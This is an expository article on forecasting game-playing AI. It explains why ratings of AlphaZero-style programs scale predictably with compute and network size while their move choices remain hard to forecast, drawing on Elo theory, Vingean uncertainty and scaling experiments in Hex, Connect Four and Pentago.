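# Predictable playing strength and unpredictable strategy in game-playing AI

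## How playing strength is measured and what it means to forecast a strategy

For decades the strongest chess programs relied on evaluations that human experts wrote and tuned by hand. In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaZero, a method by which a program, given only the rules of a game, learns by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. Researchers have since trained many programs of this kind at different sizes. In several games, strength grows with size and training regularly enough to forecast, but forecasting which moves the stronger program will play is a different problem.

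Suppose a researcher has a program for the game Connect Four and plans to train another whose neural network has ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Based on the trend that Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, fitted to agents of many sizes, the researcher can expect the new program to be rated about 350 points higher and to score about 88% against the old one, provided that training is long enough and neither program is close to perfect play. Now suppose the game is chess and the researcher wants to know how the new program, playing Black, will answer the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's bishop comes out on the third move to attack a knight. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, compared four training runs that differed only in their random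 seed. Two favoured a knight move, the Berlin defence, and two favoured a pawn move, each with a probability above 85%. Both replies are sound, and the researcher could not predict from a rating forecast which one a fifth run would favour. Because the two results come from different games, they illustrate the contrast between forecasting strength and forecasting strategy but do not measure it.

### Ratings

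The rating in such forecasts is an Elo rating, after Arpad Elo, who devised the system for chess players. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If player $i$ has the rating $r_i$ and player $j$ the rating $r_j$, the expected score of $i$ in a game between them is

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take players with ratings of 1,700 and 1,500. The exponent for the stronger one is −200/400, or −0.5; ten to that power is about 0.316; and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. The stronger player should collect some 76 points from 100 games. The formula leaves open how: 76 wins and 24 losses would do, and so would 52 wins and 48 draws. As Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, points out, the expected score equals the probability of winning only where draws cannot happen.

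Statisticians know the same relation as the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each player a positive number $\gamma$, the player's strength, and makes the expected score a share of the two strengths combined:

$$E_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

The two formulas agree if $r = 400 \log_{10} \gamma$. Substituting this into the Elo formula turns $10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}$ into $\gamma_j/\gamma_i$, and multiplying the numerator and denominator by $\gamma_i$ gives the Bradley-Terry form. A gap of 200 points is a strength ratio of about 3.16 to 1, which again gives 3.16/4.16, or about 0.76, and a gap of 400 points is a ratio of 10 to 1.

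Elo himself used the normal curve rather than the logistic curve in the formula above, but *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) notes that most modern versions have switched to the Bradley-Terry form, which is logistic. A chess federation updates a player's rating after each game by adding $K(s - E)$, where $s$ is the actual score, $E$ the expected score and $K$ a step size. With $K = 20$, the favourite in the example loses about five points for a draw. Szczecinski shows that this rule matches a standard statistical procedure, maximum-likelihood estimation by small steps, only when the expected score follows the logistic curve, which is a good reason to use it.

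Researchers who test programs can run as many games as they like and fit all the ratings at once, which works better than updating them after each game. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) had each pair of Hex agents play 1,024 games, with each agent playing each colour in half of them. Only the differences between ratings affect predictions, so the zero point has to be chosen. Jones set it at perfect play, which an existing program could supply on small boards. Giving each player a single rating also assumes that players can be ranked so that higher-ranked ones tend to beat lower-ranked ones. Elo ratings can't predict who wins in rock-paper-scissors, because each choice beats one of the others and loses to the other.

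The logarithm in the rating matters for forecasting. Suppose that ratings rise along a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of some resource $X$, such as training compute or parameter count, with a slope of $c$ points for each tenfold increase. Then strength is proportional to $X^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha = c/400$, and the expected score depends only on the ratio of the two players' resources:

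$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + (X_j/X_i)^{\alpha}}$$

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that the straight lines in many published plots of rating correspond to power laws in strength. Forecasting a rating therefore means fitting a line to the ratings of small agents and extending it to larger ones. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also applies this procedure to single-player tasks, by setting agents against one another in simulated two-player games and fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to the results.

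### How AlphaZero chooses a move and learns from it

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and outputs a policy prior, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value, which estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At the start of training, the network's parameters are random, so both outputs are useless.

The program does not simply play the move with the highest prior. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which in the training of AlphaZero meant 800 passes for every move. Each pass starts at the current position and walks down a growing tree of continuations. At each position $s$ along the way it takes the move $a$ with the largest value of

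$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

which is the form that Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives for a small chess program of the same type. $Q$ is the average value that earlier passes found behind the move, $P$ is its prior, $N(s)$ counts the visits to the position and $N(s,a)$ the visits to the move; $c$ is a constant, 1.5 in Braun's program. The second term favours moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result enters the averages of every move on the path.

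Braun illustrates the effect with a move that wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply. Suppose that after 100 visits to the position, the pawn-winning move has a prior of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, while a quieter move has a prior of 0.05, 4 visits and an average of 0.05. Their totals are about 0.21 and 0.20, so the next pass examines the pawn-winning move again. If further passes find the dangerous reply and the move's average falls to 0.08, the quieter move gets the next visit. After enough passes, the distribution of visits may differ considerably from the prior.

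The program then chooses its move according to the visit counts. In self-play it plays both sides, and without some randomness every game would be the same. McGrath and colleagues describe the usual ways to vary the games. The program adds random noise to the prior, and for the first thirty plies (a ply is one move by one side) it picks each move at random, with probabilities that depend on the visit counts. After that it plays the most-visited move. At the end of the game, the rules determine the outcome $z$.

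Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ so as to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

in which $v$ is the network's value estimate, $p_a$ its prior for move $a$ and $\pi_a$ the share of the search that went to $a$; the last term, whose $c$ is a different constant, keeps the parameters small. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result and the second pulls the prior towards the outcome of the search. The adjusted network guides the next searches, these produce somewhat better games, and the cycle repeats. In chess Silver and colleagues ran it through 44 million games. Copies of the network saved along the way, called checkpoints, let researchers go back and see what the program would have played at each stage.

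The second term of the loss measures how well the network forecasts the moves of a stronger player, which is the same network with search added. The difference in strength can be very large. Braun's finished network is rated 1,658 when it plays straight from its prior and 3,251 when it searches 100,000 times per move.

### Moves, repertoires, plans and tactics

Strategy here means what a player does, as opposed to how often it wins. Its smallest unit is a single move in a given position. An opening repertoire is a set of habits, such as how often the player starts with the king's pawn and how it responds to the Ruy Lopez. A plan takes many moves, such as advancing the pawns on one wing until a file opens for the rooks. A forecast of the plan may be right even when forecasts of its individual moves are wrong, because the moves can come in several orders and depend on the opponent's replies.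 A tactic is a short forcing sequence that wins material or the game, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Once the position is on the board, a tactic is often the easiest thing to forecast, since only one move works and a competent forecaster can find it, but forecasting whether the position will arise is much harder.

The simplest measure for single moves is the move match rate, the share of positions in which the forecaster's first choice is the move the player made. The best-studied players are people. The model in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which uses both players' ratings and the preceding positions, reached 57.1% on fast online games, compared with 55.9% for the best earlier system. That test left out the first ten moves of each game, which a model can easily memorise, and moves made when the player was short of time. *Predicting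 Human Chess Moves* (2025) found its models less certain as games went from the opening towards the middlegame, so match rates from different sets of positions are hard to compare. The same paper also measures how often the player's move is among the forecaster's top three.

A match rate ignores how confident the forecaster was. If a player chooses between two equal moves by tossing a coin, even the best possible forecaster matches only half the time and looks mediocre. *UniMaia* (2026) therefore also reports the average probability that a model gave to the move actually played. The more common measure is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. With base 2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. A forecast of 50% for the move played gives a loss of 1 bit, and a forecast of 12.5% gives 3 bits. Suppose a forecaster has studied one of the AlphaZero runs that favour the Berlin defence,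 and so gives the knight move 93% and the pawn move 2%. If the program plays the knight move, the loss is 0.1 bits. If it comes from another run and plays the pawn move, the loss is 5.6 bits. A more cautious forecaster who gave each move 50% would have a loss of 1 bit either way. Some papers, including *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), report perplexity, which converts the average log loss into a number of equally likely moves, so an average of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8.

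Entropy describes how a player spreads its choices over moves, not how well someone forecasts them. For a player who chooses move $a$ with probability $p_a$, it is $-\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$, and 2 raised to that power gives the effective number of moves in use. White has 20 legal first moves in chess, so an untrained network that spreads its prior evenly over them has an entropy of 4.32 bits. McGrath and colleagues found that after a million training steps, the entropy in three runs was between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to seven or eight equally likely moves. Noise in self-play keeps some probability on every first move, so the program's repertoire in a serious match would be narrower. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) applies the same measure to whole opening lines, and its estimates fit an older conjecture that the number of playable lines is roughly the square root of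 the number of legal ones.

A forecaster's average log loss equals the player's entropy plus a surplus that is never negative and is zero only when the forecaster gives every move its true probability. Entropy is therefore the lowest average log loss a forecaster can achieve, however much it knows about the player.

Forecasts of plans are harder to score because two observers may disagree about whether a plan took place. Researchers can instead average features of play over many games. *Diversifying AI* (2023) compared several AlphaZero policies this way, measuring how often each kind of piece stood on each square and how many different opening moves the policies tried. Two of the policies lost the right to castle earlier than the others, whether by castling or by moving the king or a rook. A forecast of this difference could be checked, although the difference falls well short of a plan.

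### Where the unpredictability comes from

The most obvious source of unpredictability is that the agent randomises its moves. AlphaZero turns visit counts into move probabilities by raising each count to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescaling. If one move has 600 visits and another 200, their probabilities are 75% and 25% at a temperature of 1, and 90% and 10% at 0.5. Experimenters can remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the program always play the first move. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, explain that rating games use a temperature of zero, or a low one to avoid deterministic play, but they found that agents repeat a few popular games at very low temperatures. Braun instead got variety by starting the rating matches from 50 set openings, each played once with each colour, so the rating doesn't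 reflect which openings the program would have chosen itself.

Training runs also differ, so someone forecasting before training starts does not know which of many possible programs will result. Suppose half of all runs produce a program that always answers the Ruy Lopez with the knight, and the other half produce one that always answers with the pawn. Every finished program then has zero entropy in that position, but the forecaster faces one bit of uncertainty until they examine the finished network.

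A finished program with its temperature at zero can be unpredictable to a forecaster who cannot compute what it computes, even though nothing about the program is hidden or random. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can get its next move by running it, but that lets the program play instead of forecasting its move. The interesting forecaster has fewer resources, such as a smaller network, a shallower search, or only a human mind. Someone who has Braun's network but no time to search is like a player rated 1,658 guessing the moves of one rated 3,251. This kind of unpredictability depends on both the forecaster and the agent, and it is the kind that ought to grow as the agent's lead over the forecaster widens.

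### Comparing like with like

An obvious objection to contrasting predictable strength with unpredictable strategy is that it compares an average with a single event. A rating summarises hundreds or thousands of games, whereas most stories about these programs' strategy describe one startling move.

The complaint has force, since ratings are predictable partly because they average the results of many games. In a single game without draws, a forecaster who knows both ratings exactly gives a 200-point favourite a 76% chance of winning. That forecaster's average log loss is about 0.80 bits, against 1 bit for someone who knows nothing and says 50%, so knowing the players' strength perfectly removes only a fifth of the uncertainty about one result. Over the 1,024 games that Jones used per pair, the same favourite should win about 778, and chance will seldom move that total by more than 30. Shorter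 matches are less precise, and Braun's 100-game matches leave an uncertainty of about 45 points either way.

A fairer comparison would measure strength and strategy at the same level of aggregation. It would compare the result of one game with the choice of one move, and a rating with statistics over many games, such as an opening's frequency, the average number of moves before castling or the entropy of a repertoire. Many of these statistics quite possibly follow smooth curves too.

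Averaging does not make everything predictable, however. Each network's prior over replies to the Ruy Lopez was already a kind of average over many self-play games, and more games from the same run would only have confirmed its preference. Averaging over training runs would remove the difference between networks, but the result, an even split between a knight move and a pawn move, would not describe any of the four programs that McGrath and colleagues trained.

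## Theory: why results can be forecast when moves cannot

Averaging over many games makes ratings easier to forecast than moves, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the result of a single game can also be easier to forecast than its moves. An amateur playing the world chess champion can confidently predict that the champion will win, despite having little idea what the champion will play on move 12.

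### The weaker forecaster

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the theory of artificial intelligence, imagines the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Both play so much better than Yudkowsky that he can only guess the move he himself thinks best, so he makes the same forecast for either player. His belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't help him predict their moves, but it does lead him to expect that the game will end in one of the vast number of winning positions for Kasparov. He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident about the destination, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town.

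*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, argues that the moves have to be unpredictable, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match. Someone who could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Anyone who can't play that well therefore can't predict all of its moves. The term refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had the same difficulty writing about minds greater than his own.

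As a player gets stronger, its results become easier to forecast, but only if its lead over the opponent also grows. In a game without draws, the uncertainty about the winner falls from 0.80 bits at a lead of 200 rating points to 0.08 bits at a lead of 800, where the expected score is 99%. When two programs are equally strong, a human who is much weaker than both can't forecast their moves or, if there is a winner, which program will win.

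A person can predict a game's result better than the moves that lead to it, though this may seem odd. Arbital illustrates the point with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, a human forecaster assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The forecaster is exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but expects much worse results from RandomBlue.

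A queen sacrifice shows why Deep Blue and RandomBlue differ. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 2% chance that giving up the queen wins by force, and that Deep Blue will give it up only if it does. The forecaster therefore gives the sacrifice a probability of 2%. If Deep Blue then plays it, the forecaster should be almost sure that it works. RandomBlue also gives up its queen 2% of the time, but it does so whether or not the sacrifice works. The chance that it works is still 2%, and the forecaster will probably win easily. A list of probabilities for Deep Blue's moves omits the fact that Deep Blue chooses them because they are good.

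In a companion post, *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky uses Kasparov in place of Deep Blue and writes that the randomised player would sometimes make dreadful moves that the real Kasparov never would, such as starting the game by pushing the pawn in front of the king's knight two squares. Some readers objected that if Kasparov would never do this, a good forecaster should give the move a probability of zero, so the randomised player would never do it either. They are right about the example, but a weak forecaster can't give every bad move a probability of zero without knowing which moves are bad. If the serious blunders in each position have a combined probability of only 1%, the randomised player will make at least one in about a third of games in which it plays 40 moves, since 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.33.

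Another reader asked what would happen if Kasparov himself supplied the probabilities for his own moves, and expected the resulting randomised player to be extremely strong. On this view, the randomised player is weak because the forecaster knows little about chess, and it would get stronger as the forecaster improved. Someone else thought that occasional slips would still make it lose to the real Kasparov.

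The same post drew an objection to the idea that surprise is a sign of strength. An opponent who moves at random is also impossible to predict, and each absurd move makes that opponent more likely to lose. The objection is correct. A surprising move alone could be brilliant or terrible, so the argument needs earlier evidence of strength, such as a rating.

In the comments on *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader compared Kasparov to a pinball, which is sure to end up in the hole at the bottom even though nobody can calculate its path among the bumpers. Another reader replied that the probability of each bounce would be enough to work out that the ball would reach the hole, whereas the probability of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to work out that he would win. A different commenter compared him to a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, the room will stay at about that temperature,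 but nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

A game-playing AI is like a thermostat in that both keep correcting their course towards a target. Where such a system ends up is easier to predict than the path it takes, whether or not the system is intelligent. Moves are also hard to predict because they depend on the opponent's, however strong the player is. White's twentieth move depends on Black's first nineteen, so even a forecaster much stronger than White would struggle to name it before the game starts.

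### How much prediction the argument rules out

The argument rules out perfect prediction of a stronger player, which leaves room for very good prediction. Suppose a forecaster names the program's move correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent of one another. Even if the forecaster sees each of the opponent's replies before making the next forecast, the chance of getting 40 moves in a row right is

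$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$$

or about 13%. An even chance would require an accuracy of 98.3% per move. The same forecaster can therefore look excellent or hopeless, depending on whether one counts moves or whole games.

The chance of forecasting a whole game correctly depends a good deal on whether errors are independent from move to move. Suppose that half of all games are simple and the forecaster predicts every move in them correctly, but it predicts only 90% of moves correctly in the other half. Its average accuracy is still 95%, but its chance of getting a whole game right is about 51%, nearly all of it from the simple games.

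A high match rate does not imply similar strength either. A person who played the 95% forecaster's moves would differ from the program about twice in 40 moves. If the substitutes were about as good, they would do no harm, but if one of them overlooked a checkmate, it would lose the game. Someone could therefore predict most of a stronger program's moves and still lose to it almost every time.

The argument also doesn't apply to a forecaster who has a copy of the program. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to prediction "without machine aid". A reader of that entry objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by doing its calculations on paper, but conceded that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. This doesn't contradict the argument, since a person allowed to consult a copy during the game can also play as well as the program.

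apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025), a blog post written partly as a fictional dialogue, points out that a person could in principle memorise a line of play that beats a given chess engine, if the engine doesn't randomise its moves and always has the same computing power. Such a line would be hard to find, and none would exist if the engine could already draw against perfect play. But a beginner who had memorised one would know all of the engine's moves in advance and win, even though the ratings would heavily favour the engine.

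The remaining claim is that a weaker forecaster without a copy of the player must get some moves wrong, including some that matter. Only experiments can show how many, and how quickly that number rises as the gap in strength between player and forecaster grows.

### The largest of many random numbers

Yudkowsky's argument assumes a player already known to be strong. Jones describes a toy model, pointed out by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that connects strength to compute and gives exact odds. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the player with the highest number wins.

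Let the players have compute $C_1$ and $C_2$, and let all the numbers come independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have a probability of zero. There are $C_1 + C_2$ numbers in total. Each is equally likely to be the highest, and $C_1$ of them belong to the first player, so the first player wins with probability

$$P_1 = \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

Suppose each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. A player who draws two numbers against an opponent's one wins two times out of three, because each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest. The same is true of 2,000 numbers against 1,000. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with compute in place of strength, so a player's rating is $400 \log_{10} C$ plus a constant, where $C$ is its compute. Doubling compute adds 400 × 0.301, or about 120 points, and a tenfold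 increase adds 400.

The Hex agents gained about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a player with twice the compute should win about 70% of the time, slightly more often than in the model. The model would match this if the number of draws grew slightly faster than compute, in proportion to compute raised to the power 1.25.

The derivation does not depend on how the numbers are distributed. The odds are the same whether the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 or follow a bell curve. Jones suggests that each Hex agent might have a "pool" of strategies proportional in size to its compute, and that the agent that picks the better strategy wins. If so, a forecaster could calculate the exact odds from the agents' compute without knowing what the winning strategy was.

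The forecaster would know that the strategy was likely to be a good one. The best of $C$ draws falls, on average, in the top $1/(C+1)$ of the distribution. If there are a million possible strategies, the best of 1,000 draws will typically be among the top thousand or so, and the best of 2,000 among the top 500. Extra compute narrows the range of likely strategies but doesn't identify which one will be played. When the weaker agent loses, it can't find the winning strategy among its own draws, because that strategy is better than all of them. This matches the argument about Deep Blue.

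Taken literally, however, the model does not fit repeated games well. If each agent drew its numbers once, during training, and always used the best one afterwards, the agent with the higher number would win every game between the two. The agent with double the compute would have a two-thirds chance of winning all the games, rather than winning two-thirds of them. For it to win two-thirds of the games, both agents would have to draw new numbers before each one, which is hard to reconcile with networks that have finished learning.

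The toy model also always allows a higher number, whereas Hex agents stop gaining points once they play perfectly. And it can't produce a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, although such cycles should be common among players of middling strength according to the spinning-top account of games.

Even a perfect match between the predicted and observed odds would be little evidence for the mechanism, because different processes lead to the same formula. For example, two players could be racing to find a winning idea, each with a constant chance per second of finding it, in proportion to its compute. The first player would find it first with probability $C_1/(C_1 + C_2)$, even though this process never compares the quality of strategies. Jones calls the resemblance "serendipity" on the evidence so far and hopes to see whether it holds in other games. The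 model is more useful for showing that someone can know the odds exactly without knowing anything about how the winner will play.

### Moves of nearly equal value

A stronger player's move often surprises the forecaster without being better than the expected move. Suppose a program has two possible replies in a position, with expected scores of 0.500 and 0.498 against an equal opponent. Always choosing the second lowers its expected score by 0.002 points each time the position comes up. Between evenly matched players, one rating point corresponds to about 0.0014 points per game, so the habit would lower the program's rating by about 1.4 points if the position arose in every game, and by about 0.14 if it arose in one game in ten.

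Experimenters would hardly notice an effect of 0.002. In games without draws, the average score over $n$ games between equal players has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Reducing this to 0.001, half the size of the effect, would take 250,000 games, all of which reached the position. Two programs can therefore have opposite habits but ratings too close to tell apart, so forecasting a program's rating does not help predict which habit it will have.

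The choices multiply over the course of a game. If a program meets 20 positions in which two moves are about equally good, it has 2²⁰, or roughly a million, ways to get through them with almost the same expected score. That amounts to 20 bits of uncertainty about its moves, and knowing its rating removes almost none of it. Moves should therefore be hard to forecast in positions like these and easier in tactical positions where only one move works. The even split between two sound replies to the Ruy Lopez in repeated training runs fits this prediction well.

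Arbital leaves exact ties out of the argument about Deep Blue, on the grounds that they are unlikely when a program searches deeply and calculates values to many decimal places. But when one move scores only 0.0001 higher than another, the difference may have little to do with the game and may come instead from the random numbers used to start training or the moment the search stopped. In that case, knowing more about chess won't help a forecaster predict the move.

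This gives a way to distinguish the two explanations. If forecasts fail because the player is stronger, errors should become rarer as the forecaster approaches the player's strength. If they fail because of near-ties between moves, many errors will remain even when the forecaster and player are equally strong, and the forecaster's choices would have been just as good as the moves played.

*Four Data Science Curveballs*, a set of slides on the computer analysis of human chess, uses two measures that could help with such a test. The first is how often the player chose the engine's top-ranked move. The second also counts any move the engine valued equally. The difference between them is the share of positions in which the player chose a different move that the engine rated just as highly.

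Deciding which moves count as nearly equal is harder than it sounds. As apriiori notes, different engines can give different evaluations of the same move, and a single engine's evaluation may change with a longer search. Elite players also play moves that engines rate as inferior. They may prepare an opening that gives up as much as 30 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) because they expect the opponent not to know it, and in very fast games they sometimes give up half a pawn or more, by the engine's evaluation, to reach a complicated position that they expect to handle better. In such cases the best move depends partly on the opponent. This widens the range of sensible choices more for people than for AlphaZero-type programs, which train only against themselves and don't prepare for particular opponents.

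### Perfect play

Even a player who knows everything about a game may have several equally good moves. In noughts and crosses, two perfect players always draw, and all nine first moves preserve the draw. A forecaster who knows only that both players are perfect faces log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, of uncertainty about the opening move and none about the result. If the first player takes a corner, however, the second player must take the centre to avoid losing, so that reply is certain. Arbital treats very simple games as an exception, since a person who already knows the best play can't meet a stronger player. Even without a difference in skill, though, that person can't be sure which of several equally good moves a player will choose.

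The same thing probably happens in larger games. A participant in the online forum discussion *Is chess fundamentally harder to "effectively" solve than Go?* observes that checkers is a draw with perfect play but still has an extensive theory of openings. This is only weak evidence that many openings are equally good, because players also study openings to set problems for imperfect opponents.

The chess programmer cosmobobak, who develops one of the strongest engines, distinguishes two kinds of perfect player. The first never makes a move that worsens the theoretical result, and chooses arbitrarily among the remaining moves. cosmobobak thinks chess is a draw and that every first move for White preserves the draw except two pawn moves that weaken the king. Nobody has proved this, but if it is true, this player can choose any of 18 of the 20 first moves. If it picks among them with equal probability,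 its entropy is 4.17 bits, compared with 4.32 bits for an untrained network, so its first move is hardly any easier to forecast.

The second kind of perfect player chooses whatever move gives it the highest expected score against its current opponent. It would play a theoretically losing move against Stockfish if it knew Stockfish would fail to punish that move. cosmobobak expects Stockfish to draw easily with the first player and lose to the second, and guesses that the two players are thousands of rating points apart. Neither player exists, so nobody can check this, but the reasoning is plausible. A player that never throws away a draw needn't be good at setting problems for its opponent, and a rating depends on how often it wins.

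If so, knowing that a player is perfect is not enough to forecast even its rating. Part of this difficulty remains in Hex, even though Hex has no draws. The first player can always force a win, so a perfect player who moves second starts from a position where every move loses in theory. Some of those moves give an imperfect opponent more chances to make a mistake than others do, but the definition of perfect play gives no reason to prefer them.

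## Training experiments: strength against compute and network size

Hex can be played on a board of any size, which makes it convenient for measuring how strength grows with training. Players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. A larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. Jones could therefore train agents on small boards with little compute and check how well their results predicted the ratings of agents trained on larger boards with more compute.

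### Hex on seven sizes of board

Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each, and some trained much longer than others. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, which played about 700 million rating games. Every agent searched a tree of 64 positions per move. The training took about 500 hours of computing on gaming graphics cards.

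In a single run, the rating follows an S-shaped curve. It starts at the level of random play, climbs, and then levels off. Jones took the best rating that any agent reached at each level of compute and called the resulting line the compute frontier. Between random and perfect play, the frontier is close to

$$r = 510 \log_{10} C - 430\,b - 4400$$

where $C$ is the training compute in FLOP and $b$ is the number of cells along one side of the board. The formula applies only between a ceiling of zero, the rating of perfect play, and a floor of $570 - 270b$, the rating of random play. At a given level of compute, each increase in board size lowers the rating by 430 points. Winning those points back takes $10^{430/510}$, or about seven, times as much compute.

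Some figures in Jones's text don't match the fitted parameters. He writes that the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 points with each increase in board size, but the fitted floor gives 270 points per increase and a total gap of 1,860 points on the 9×9 board. His appendix gives a total of about 2,000, which supports the fit. He also writes that the compute needed to improve on random play at all grows fourfold with each increase in board size, but the fitted lines imply a factor of about two.

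Jones wanted to know whether the frontier would have sudden jumps. A jump at some level of compute might mean that the agents had discovered a key idea, and a jump at some board size might mean that the game had become complex enough for such an idea to exist. He found no jumps. Agents may still have made sudden discoveries, since each might add only a few points, but nobody could tell from the frontier when one happened. Jones cautions that the smoothness may be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

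### Forecasting strength on a 9×9 board

For a 9×9 board the formula becomes $r = 510 \log_{10} C - 8270$. Setting $r$ to zero gives $\log_{10} C \approx 16.2$, so perfect play takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An agent trained with a tenth of that should be rated 510 points lower and score about 5% against a perfect player.

Jones worried that rock-paper-scissors cycles among the agents might have distorted the ratings, so he also rated each agent only on its games against one top agent, playing 64,000 games per agent. The frontier had the same shape but different parameters: a gain of 600 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a loss of 590 for each one-step increase in board size, and a constant of −4,700. The table compares the two fits for a 9×9 board.

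| Training compute (FLOP) | Rating from games among all agents | Expected score against perfect play | Rating from games against one top agent | Expected score against perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | −1,130 | 0.15% | −1,610 | 0.01% |
| 10¹⁵ | −620 | 2.7% | −1,010 | 0.3% |
| 10¹⁶ | −110 | 35% | −410 | 9% |
| 10¹⁷ | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The scores assume that each player moves first in half of the games, so two perfect players score 50% each.

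When the agents are rated against the top agent, the estimated compute for perfect play is 4.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about three times the first estimate. This check is noisy for weak agents. Even under the first fit, a random player would beat a perfect one only about once in 45,000 games, so a 64,000-game match might include one or two such wins. But for agents close to perfect play, the gap between 35% and 9% is large enough to matter. The frontier is a straight line under both methods, but its slope and position depend on which agents play each other.

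Both fits include the 9×9 agents, so the table summarises results Jones already had. To test forecasts, he fitted the formula to small boards only and compared its predictions with the frontiers on larger boards. The error was small to begin with and shrank roughly exponentially as he added board sizes to the fit. Such forecasts save a great deal of compute, since the longest runs on a 6×6 board used about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, 1/250 of the limit on a 9×9 board.

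Forecasts become less certain further from the data. For an 11×11 board, the forecast for perfect play is 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP with the first set of parameters and 4.5 × 10¹⁸ with the second, more than five times as much. Either figure would be difficult to check, because MoHex, the program Jones used as his perfect player, plays perfectly only on boards up to 9×9.

### Training more or searching more

An agent can also use more compute while it plays, by searching more positions before each move. Jones tested his 9×9 snapshots with search trees of 1 to 512 positions and found that an agent trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one position. For example, an agent trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP that searches 60 positions per move should be about as strong as one trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP that searches four.

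At this rate, a tenfold increase in search raises the rating about as much as a sevenfold increase in training, or about 430 points on the rising part of the frontier. The gains eventually level off because each snapshot's rating follows an S-shaped curve as its search grows. For comparison, Braun's chess network reached about 2,400 with 64 searches per move and 3,251 with 100,000, an average gain of roughly 270 points for each tenfold increase. This average is approximate because the two ratings come from different tests.

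Jones was surprised that training and search could replace each other so easily, because he had expected search to need much less compute than training. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play in every position the agent might meet.

Whether to use more compute for training or for search depends on how much the program will be used. Jones found that a network with 500,000 parameters was enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board. Evaluating one position with it takes about 500,000 FLOP, so a 64-position search uses about 32 million FLOP per move. Raising the training compute from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP would reduce the compute needed per move by about 30 million FLOP, if the network stayed the same size. The total reduction would match the extra training compute after 300 million moves, which is a lot for a program that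 plays a few matches but not for one that plays the public online.

### Connect Four and Pentago

Jones varied network size and training length together, and his formula includes only the compute they use. Neumann and Gros studied the two separately, training AlphaZero agents of many sizes on two games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a vertical grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they place marbles on a board and try to line up five, rotating a quarter of the board after each placement. The researchers repeated each setting with six random seeds and rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago.

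When every agent trained for 10,000 steps, long enough for compute not to hold it back, strength grew as a power of the number of parameters $N$. When training compute was limited and each agent had the best size for its budget, strength grew as a power of compute:

$$\gamma \propto N^{0.88} \qquad\qquad \gamma \propto C^{0.55}$$

These exponents are for Connect Four. They are similar in Pentago, at 0.87 for parameters and 0.55 for training compute, although a Pentago position can have up to 288 possible moves and a Connect Four position at most seven. An agent with twice its opponent's parameters should score about 65%, and one with twice its opponent's training compute about 59%.

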